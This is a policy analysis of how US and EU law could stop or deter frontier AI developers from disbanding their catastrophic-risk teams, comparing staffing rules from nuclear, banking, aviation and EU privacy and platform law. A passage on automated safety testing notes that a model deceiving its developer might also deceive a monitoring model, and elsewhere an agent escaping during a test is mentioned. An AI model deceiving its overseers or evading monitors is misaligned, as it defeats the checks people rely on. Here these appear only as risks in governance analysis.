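Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and the public benefit named in its charter. This duty makes it harder for shareholders to challenge directors for spending money on an expensive safety team, but it does much less to stop directors from closing one. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the duty, and shareholders can sue only if they together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a private company worth $1 trillion, that stake would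 be worth $20 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, so going public would make these suits much easier to start.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured so that its main business became a public benefit corporation controlled by its original nonprofit. It needed California and Delaware not to object. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware had a say because its Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

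The conditions centre on the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these terms:

- The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds.
- A separate contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security.
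- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the business's board, whose meetings he can attend.
- On safety and security issues, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- OpenAI must tell the Attorney General in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

None of these terms requires OpenAI to keep a safety team, but they could make it harder to close one. Disbanding the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities looks like an action on safety and security, so the committee could argue that the closure needed its approval. The directors could not justify the closure on cost savings alone. They could still argue that spreading the specialists through the company would serve the mission better, which is close to what OpenAI said when it dissolved its Superalignment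 team in 2024.

Another clause requires the business to lend staff and other resources to the nonprofit, without charge, when the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The safety committee might therefore be able to get some specialists of its own, as long as the business still employed any.

Unlike the White House Accord, the California agreement is binding. It ends only if both sides agree in writing, and the San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, called the mission-only rule and the committee's powers "silver linings".

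Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. One of them, Weissman, called its control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The two boards can also overlap almost entirely, since the agreement requires only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the business's board. And the public cannot enforce the conditions. *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (Economic Security Project, 2026) describes a coalition of more than 50 organisations that thinks the deal protects the nonprofit's mission too weakly but could only ask the Attorney General to revisit it.

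The attorneys general have ways to find out about a closure. Senior people from the business must be available to meet California's office every quarter, so an official could ask how many people work on catastrophic risk. But OpenAI would not have to disclose the closure in advance unless it also changed the committee's authority or its own corporate governance.

### A team disbanded on 1 March 2027

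Suppose a developer has $40 billion in annual revenue and has signed the EU Code's safety chapter. On 1 March 2027, it disbands its 40-person catastrophic-risk team. Some of the specialists leave the company, and the rest join product teams. In version A of this example, the developer's published framework states, "Our Catastrophic Risk Team of 40 full-time specialists reviews every frontier model before release." In version B, it states, "Responsible staff review every frontier model before release."

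The table applies if current laws are still in force, the company leaves the framework on its website unchanged, and a few product engineers review the one model it releases after disbanding the team. The US figures cover only the listed violations and leave out state consumer law.

| Authority | Possible violations in version A | Largest penalty in version A | Possible violations in version B | Largest penalty in version B |
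|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Breaking the framework by closing the team; releasing a model without the team's review; a false statement | $3 million (0.0075% of revenue) | None | None |
| New York | The same three | $7 million (0.0175%) | Too little detail in the framework | $1 million (0.0025%) |
| Illinois | A false statement | $1 million (0.0025%) | None | None |
| EU | Failing to assess or reduce systemic risk properly | $1.2 billion (3%) | The same | $1.2 billion (3%) |
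| FTC | A deceptive claim | No civil penalty for a first offence | None | None |

In California, the company in version A could avoid all three violations by rewriting its framework before it closed the team. If it adopted the new framework on 1 March, it would have 30 days, until 31 March, to publish it with a justification.

It is unclear which text binds the company during those 30 days. The Attorney General could argue that a developer has to comply with the framework on its website until it publishes another. The company could reply that the 30-day period would be pointless if the new version did not already apply. A careful company would avoid this dispute by publishing the new text first, and could then close the team the next day.

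In version B, the company would not have to publish or report anything in California, because "responsible staff" still review the models. The product engineers qualify because they are staff and are responsible for the review. The company could still break the law if nobody did the review, or if an executive told a reporter that the old team still existed.

New York's law has largely the same duties, including the 30-day deadline, but the total penalty is higher because the second and third violations could cost $3 million each. Version B is also riskier in New York, because its two words about staff may not satisfy the law's "in detail" requirement. But that violation would have begun when the law took effect on 1 January, two months before the company closed the team.

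Illinois's framework and audit duties start in 2028, too late to cover the closure. But its ban on false statements starts on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review, so a company that kept telling the public it had a safety team of 40 after dissolving it could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The company could rewrite its framework to match its remaining staff before the first audit.

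The framework's wording matters least in the EU, because Commitment 8 of the Code applies to signatories whatever their frameworks say. In both versions, the company would have to consider whether the product engineers had enough time, expertise and independence. If the company approved a revised framework on 1 March, it would have to send the new version to the AI Office, with its reasons, within five business days, by 8 March.

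The Commission could fine the company only by showing that it had breached the AI Act itself, for example if its engineers had missed an obvious danger in the new model. The maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, more than a hundred times the three states' maximum penalties combined, but the actual fine would probably be far smaller.

The company would not have to tell the FTC about the closure. In version A, the FTC could treat the sentence on the website as deceptive once the team was gone, and would probably settle for an order against further false claims. If the company broke that order, it could owe $53,088 for each violation. If a violation were counted every day for a year, the total would be about $19 million, or 0.05 per cent of revenue. In version B, there would be no false statement for the FTC to challenge.

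### Do these laws reward vague frameworks?

In both versions the same 40 people stop doing the same work, so the public faces the same risk. But the company in version A could owe the three states $11 million, while the company in version B would owe at most $1 million, only because the first company was more specific about its safety work.

Ambiguity in OpenAI's framework may already have helped it in its dispute with the Midas Project, by giving it a defence that clearer wording would have removed. This advantage is limited, because the company in version A can protect itself by changing its framework before closing the team. But it would then have to publish a justification, and news that it had closed its catastrophic-risk team would be embarrassing.

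At the salaries OpenAI advertises, 40 specialists would cost roughly $12 million to $18 million a year. Disbanding the team would therefore save the company money within the first year, even if all three states won the maximum penalties in the table.

There are good reasons to doubt that frameworks will become emptier. Officials in New York or Brussels who read "responsible staff" in a framework will probably ask who those people are, as will Illinois auditors from 2028. In September 2026, 25 attorneys general asked Congress to require "experienced leaders to make critical safety decisions unburdened by profit maximization". A developer that wants to avoid a strict federal law has a reason to show that it already has such people.

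A company with a vaguely worded framework can still be held to what it says elsewhere. California's case against OpenAI relies on the company's public assurances about controls and oversight. Companies have to give some assurances because customers and voters are worried. In an Associated Press-NORC poll that CBS News cites, 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast. A company that described its safety staff in two words would look worse than a rival that named its experts.

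Some developers ask for stricter rules. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but by August 2026 wanted California to extend it. An expert told Fortune that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That may be true, but this motive would still give OpenAI a reason to want detailed duties.

These pressures will probably influence testing more than staffing. A regulator or customer can read a test result and ask for more, and developers already compete over how thorough their safety reports look. So far, no leading developer competes over the size of its catastrophic-risk team, and no regulator asks for that number. The public also has to learn of a closure before it can react. People learned about OpenAI's team closures mainly from departing employees and reporters, and would have to rely on the same sources in version B.

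## How do other laws require safety staff, and would such a rule suit AI developers?

US law requires nuclear plants, large banks and airlines to have particular safety staff. EU law requires many companies to have someone responsible for privacy, and the largest online platforms to have people responsible for the risks those platforms create. These EU rules already apply to some frontier developers, but they don't deal with catastrophic risk from AI models.

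A similar rule could work for AI if it required a senior officer with direct access to the board. Requiring a fixed number of specialists would be harder to justify, because nobody knows how many a developer needs. Research on other industries is mixed on whether such officers reduce harm.

### Licensed operators at nuclear plants

The clearest grade 1 duty in US law applies to the people who run nuclear reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attaches standard terms to power reactor licences, and its *Conditions of licenses* lists the minimum number of operators for each shift. A site with one reactor needs two senior operators and two operators while the reactor is running. At some sites where several running reactors share a control room, the minimum is two senior operators and four operators.

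Each of these people needs a personal licence from the NRC, so a company can't meet the minimum by changing someone's job title. When workers alter the reactor core, for example by loading fuel, a licensed senior operator must supervise them directly and may not have any other duties at the time.

The NRC adopted the table in July 1983, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Before the accident, a plant needed only one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. The NRC had already told plants in 1980 to keep at least two senior operators on site unless the reactor was in cold shutdown.

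The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) explains that the 1983 numbers came from several studies by the NRC, the industry and others. It also cites a standard that conventional plants should have enough licensed people for five shift rotations. At four people per shift, a plant with one reactor needs at least 20 to meet that standard.

The fixed numbers suit large conventional reactors but could be too high or too low for new designs. The NRC therefore has a newer licensing route, Part 53, under which the company proposes its own minimum. The rule, published in eCFR (the government's online copy of federal regulations) as *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, requires the company to show which safety functions people will perform and which will be automated. If a plant relies on operators to deal with accidents,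 the company must also support its numbers with studies of how people would do the work. The NRC approves the plan as part of the licence, and the company must then maintain that staffing, according to eCFR.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because reactor operators run the plant, while catastrophic-risk staff mostly study and test systems that others built. NRC's *Issue 175* notes that the table sets no minimum for staff without an operator's licence, a group that would include most of the engineers who analyse a plant's risks.

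### Risk officers, security officers and safety directors

Grade 2 duties are more common. The Federal Reserve rule in eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* requires a US bank holding company with at least $100 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer. The officer must have experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms and must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The committee's chair must not have worked for the bank in the previous three years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) sets a similar duty for somewhat smaller banks.

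The officer's pay must also be consistent with assessing the bank's risks objectively. This condition would be awkward for AI developers, which often pay staff partly in shares. A safety researcher whose shares will rise if a model launches on time has a financial reason to judge the model safe.

New York requires banks, insurers and other financial firms that it licenses to designate a chief information security officer. Under the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), this officer must be "qualified" and report to the board in writing at least once a year. The officer can work for an outside company, but the firm must then assign a senior member of its own staff to oversee that company.

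The same rule requires each firm to use enough qualified cybersecurity staff, either its own or a contractor's, to manage its risks. An earlier draft required the security officer to have adequate authority, including the power to direct sufficient resources to the work. The final version instead requires the board to confirm that management has provided those resources.

The New York department that enforces this rule will also house the state's new frontier AI office. The office probably can't impose a designated-officer rule on AI developers, but its officials will have colleagues who know how one works.

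Airlines have a simpler rule. eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* requires an airline to have a full-time director of safety, qualified through training, experience and expertise. The airline must describe the director's duties and authority in its manual, and tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 10 days if the director changes or the post becomes vacant. The FAA can approve a different set of posts if the airline shows it can operate just as safely.

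The rule is lighter for smaller operators, such as many charter companies. CustomsMobile's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 135 of this chapter* doesn't list a director of safety among the required posts, and eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 135 of this chapter* exempts operators that use only one pilot from all the listed posts.

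### Privacy and platform staff in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection officer at companies whose core activities involve regularly and systematically monitoring people, or processing sensitive data, on a large scale. The officer needs expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, but can be an outside contractor or have other duties that don't create a conflict of interest.

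Articles 37 to 39 protect the officer's independence unusually well. The company must provide the resources the officer needs, may not give instructions on how to do the job, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. A company can still dismiss the officer for unrelated reasons, although national law may be stricter. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted in principle a German rule that allows dismissal only for just cause.

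Article 41 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest existing match to a grade 3 duty. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have a compliance function that is independent of their operational functions and has "sufficient authority, stature and resources". Its head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body and can warn it about risks. The company cannot remove the head without that body's approval, and must give regulators the head's name and contact details.

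The function needs only one compliance officer, who can also be its head. But its staff are responsible for results as well as paperwork, because they must make sure the company identifies and reduces the systemic risks listed in the Act, and must organise the company's annual outside audit.

The table compares the rules. "None" means that the staffing rule itself gives no such protection, though general whistleblower or employment law may help.

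| Post | Qualifications | Independence | Access to the top | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operator | Personal NRC licence | None | None | None |
| Bank chief risk officer | Experience at large, complex financial firms | Pay must allow objective judgment | Reports to risk committee and chief executive | None |
| New York information security officer | "Qualified" | None | Written report to the board at least yearly | None |
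| Airline director of safety | Training, experience and expertise | None | None | None, but the FAA learns of a change or vacancy within 10 days |
| EU data protection officer | Expert knowledge of data protection | No instructions; no conflicting duties | Reports to the highest level of management | No dismissal for doing the job |
| DSA head of compliance | Professional qualifications and experience | Separate from operational functions | Reports to the management body | Removal needs the management body's approval |

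### Which rules already cover frontier developers

All five leading developers probably need a data protection officer, since they process personal data from very many people in the EU. That officer might check whether a model reveals someone's medical history, but has no duty to check whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. New York's cybersecurity rule could cover a developer's payments subsidiary, but not the laboratory that trains its models.

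The DSA has also begun to cover chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive this status and that its search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the 45 million threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, including those in Article 41, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

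Google and Meta already have these duties because they run services such as Google Search and Facebook. So does X, which belongs to the same corporate group as xAI. Anthropic had no designated service when the Commission made its August announcement. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* gives the maximum fine as 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. That is twice the maximum for a model provider under the AI Act.

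OpenAI will therefore soon have a legal duty to employ or engage independent compliance staff, but for different risks. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* lists these as illegal content and effects on minors, well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. A chatbot that finds and explains instructions for a weapon might threaten public security, but the theft of an unreleased model or an agent's escape during a test has little to do with a search service. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) also ties the new duties to ChatGPT's search function.

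Recital 118, in the AI Act's introductory text, presumes that a company has met the relevant AI Act duties if it builds a model into a designated platform or search engine and manages its risks under the DSA. The presumption doesn't apply to significant systemic risks that the DSA leaves out, which seem to include loss of control of a model. Having DSA compliance staff is therefore unlikely to satisfy OpenAI's duty under the AI Act to manage catastrophic risk.

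### The case for a similar rule in AI

The best argument for requiring safety staff is that a developer faces the most pressure to weaken its safety team when it most needs one. If a rival is about to release a better model, executives have a strong reason to shorten safety tests. The reported emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster testing suggest that this pressure is real. Executives would find it harder to quietly overrule an officer who takes no instructions on safety findings and can report them directly to the board.

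A legal duty would also last longer than a promise, which a developer can withdraw by rewriting its framework. Under a rule like the one for airlines, the company in the earlier example would have had to report the loss of its safety director, whatever its framework said, by 11 March, ten days after disbanding its team. If only junior staff had left, the company would have had nothing to report.

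A named officer also makes it easier to find out who made a decision. Investigators who ask why a company skipped a test may hear that the research and product teams each thought the other had approved it. Schuett discusses this problem in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), which adapts a model common in other industries. In this model, the teams that build and run the product manage its risks, a separate risk team advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check both. He argues that giving each group a clear role could reveal risks that nobody was managing and help the board oversee management.

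In his proposal for an internal audit function, he adds that auditors could serve as a contact for whistleblowers. An engineer may be more willing to take a concern to someone who reports to the board than to the manager who set the release date.

### Would companies just relabel people?

A company that didn't want a safety officer could give the title to a lawyer with no staff. Similar problems have arisen under privacy law. In 2023, data protection authorities across Europe examined the position of data protection officers and received more than 17,000 responses. The European Data Protection Board reported that many officers were fairly positive about their position, but some lacked resources, independence or a direct line to senior management, and some organisations had not appointed an officer when the law required one.

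Careful drafting can prevent some of this. Aviation law requires a full-time post, banking law requires relevant experience, and the GDPR forbids conflicting duties. An AI rule with all three conditions would exclude the lawyer in the example, but it could not make executives listen to their safety staff.

Even a weak officer might be useful to a regulator, who would have someone to question. The European authorities could find the problems with data protection officers only because the law required organisations to have them. No authority could easily review catastrophic-risk staff in the same way, because no such post exists in law.

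### How many people would be enough?

No agreed method exists for calculating how many catastrophic-risk staff a developer needs. The NRC had studies of what operators do in normal and emergency conditions at broadly similar plants, but AI developers' needs differ widely and can change within months.

This is a good reason to reject a fixed number, but it doesn't rule out every staffing rule. The laws on bank, privacy and platform staff use words such as "commensurate", "necessary" and "sufficient", and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice already agree to provide "appropriate" resources. Bank supervisors can make a vague standard work because they inspect banks regularly and can compare one with another. AI regulators have little such experience so far.

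The NRC's newer approach may suit AI better. A developer could propose its own staffing plan, listing the number of specialists in each area and the tests they would run, and then show in an exercise that the plan works. For example, the team might have to finish a full set of biological evaluations in 20 working days with two members absent. If the team failed, the company would have to hire more people or release fewer models.

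The NRC can require such a plan because nobody may run a reactor without its licence. No US regulator has that power over frontier AI, so a legislature would have to create either a licensing requirement or a penalty for having no adequate plan.

### Who would fill the posts, and who would pay?

Under a headcount rule, developers may have more trouble finding experts than paying them. If each of the five leading developers had to employ 20 specialists, they would need 100 in total. They probably employ many of these specialists already, but auditors and public bodies such as the EU's AI Office need them too. A minimum that pulled experts out of government or independent testing could weaken the checks on developers.

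Requiring a designated officer would take far fewer experts, at most one per company. Predictable legal demand might also persuade universities to train more people, although that would take years. In the nuclear industry, employers and regulators can use an exam to identify who is qualified. AI safety has no equivalent, so the first version of a rule would have to judge candidates by their experience, as the banking rule does.

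The cost of twenty specialists would be trivial for Google but could be a large part of a start-up's payroll. A strict rule could therefore protect the leading companies from competition.

Banking and aviation law give smaller firms lighter duties, and New York lets financial firms share or outsource their security officer. An AI rule could do the same, but a revenue test like California's would miss well-funded start-ups with no sales. A better rule would require at least one officer at any company above the computing threshold, and larger teams only at companies with more models or more dangerous ones.

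### Could AI systems do the safety work?

If developers keep automating their tests and monitoring, ten people with good tools may soon do what fifty do today, and a legal minimum for staff based on today's methods would waste money. It might also discourage automation that would improve the tests.

Nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem. The NRC's staff approved a staffing plan for NuScale's reactor that omitted the dedicated technical adviser conventional plants have on each shift. They first reviewed a test of the control-room crew, an analysis of the operators' tasks, and the reactor's design, which relied less on human action. NuScale had to show that the plant would be safe without the adviser before omitting the post.

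In AI, the automated inspector may also have the same faults as the model it inspects. Two models from one developer may have learned from similar data and may miss the same dangerous behaviour. A model that deceives its developer might also deceive another model. People would still have to check samples of the automated work, investigate disagreements and decide when to stop a release.

The NRC's newer rules require even a highly automated plant to let licensed operators shut down the reactor immediately from wherever they are working. A comparable AI rule might set no staffing minimum for routine testing but require a qualified person with authority to stop the run to be on duty whenever a developer tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

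### Should the law regulate results instead?

Many critics of staffing rules would prefer the law to set how safe a model has to be and let each company decide how to achieve it. A company that found a cheaper way to prevent disasters could then use it. This works well for factory smoke, which an inspector can measure. It is harder with catastrophic risk, because disasters are rare and a company may go years without one through luck.

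Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, discuss an approach between these two, in which the law requires companies to study their own risks and plan how to reduce them, without specifying the methods or the result. They argue that it suits industries in which companies differ widely and regulators find results hard to measure, which fairly describes frontier AI. SB 53 mostly takes this approach.

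There is some evidence that management-based rules can work. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied about 31,000 US manufacturing plants, some of them in 14 states that required plants to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Plants under those rules reduced their releases more than other plants did. But outsiders could see whether the plans were working because plants already had to report their releases to the federal government every year, and nobody can measure catastrophic risk that way.

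In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI laboratories, universities and other organisations. Of these, 98 per cent agreed that laboratories should commission third-party audits of powerful models before release. An outside auditor has no product to release and can compare several companies.

But auditors visit only occasionally, and if nobody at the company ran a test or saved the logs, the auditors may only be able to report that the evidence is missing. Auditors can also find that a team is understaffed, as auditors in Illinois may from 2028, but somebody must have the power to make the company fix it. Audits and staffing duties therefore work better together than alone.

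### Have safety officers reduced harm elsewhere?

Most of the evidence about officers comes from banking. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. But these banks chose to have strong risk officers, so cautious management could explain both the officers and the better results.

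Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that large US banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new and risky financial derivatives. They suggest that many of the officers saw their job as maximising returns for a given level of risk, and that trading managers became less careful once somebody else was responsible for risk. This gives some support to Musk's view that safety is everyone's job, because a product team may worry less about catastrophic risk once another department is responsible for it.

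Both studies mostly cover the period before the Federal Reserve's 2014 rule, so neither measures the effect of a legal duty. Such a duty can fail. Silicon Valley Bank had no permanent chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, although federal rules required one, and it collapsed in March 2023. The vacancy probably didn't cause the collapse, since the bank had bought the bonds that ruined it well before the vacancy began. But the rule did not ensure that the bank had a permanent officer when interest rates rose and the danger became urgent.

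Minimum staffing numbers have better evidence in at least one field, nursing. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared hospitals in Queensland, Australia, before and after a law limited the number of patients per nurse. The odds that a patient would die within 30 days fell by about 11 per cent in the 27 hospitals the law covered, and did not fall in 28 others. The researchers could measure this because hospitals treat thousands of patients and record every death. A legislature setting a minimum for AI developers would have no comparable data on catastrophes.

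### What an AI rule could borrow

A modest AI rule could use parts of several of these laws, though the evidence doesn't justify copying any of them whole. Each frontier developer would appoint a full-time catastrophic-risk officer with relevant experience, who would report directly to an independent committee of the board. Executives could not tell the officer what to conclude, and could not remove the officer without the committee's approval. The company would have 10 days to tell a regulator about a vacancy.

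The officer would also give the committee and the regulator a yearly staffing plan that lists the number of full-time specialists, the contractors, the computing power for tests and the work assigned to AI systems. The law would not need to set a minimum at first. After two or three years, the regulator would have comparable figures from every developer and could check whether companies with very small teams missed more tests or discovered dangerous capabilities later than others.

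This would cost each company, including smaller entrants, little more than one senior salary and some paperwork. A determined company could still choose an officer who would not challenge it, or ignore a good one. But the public would no longer have to rely on former employees to learn that a company had closed its catastrophic-risk team, because the officer would have to report the specialists' departure in the next staffing plan.
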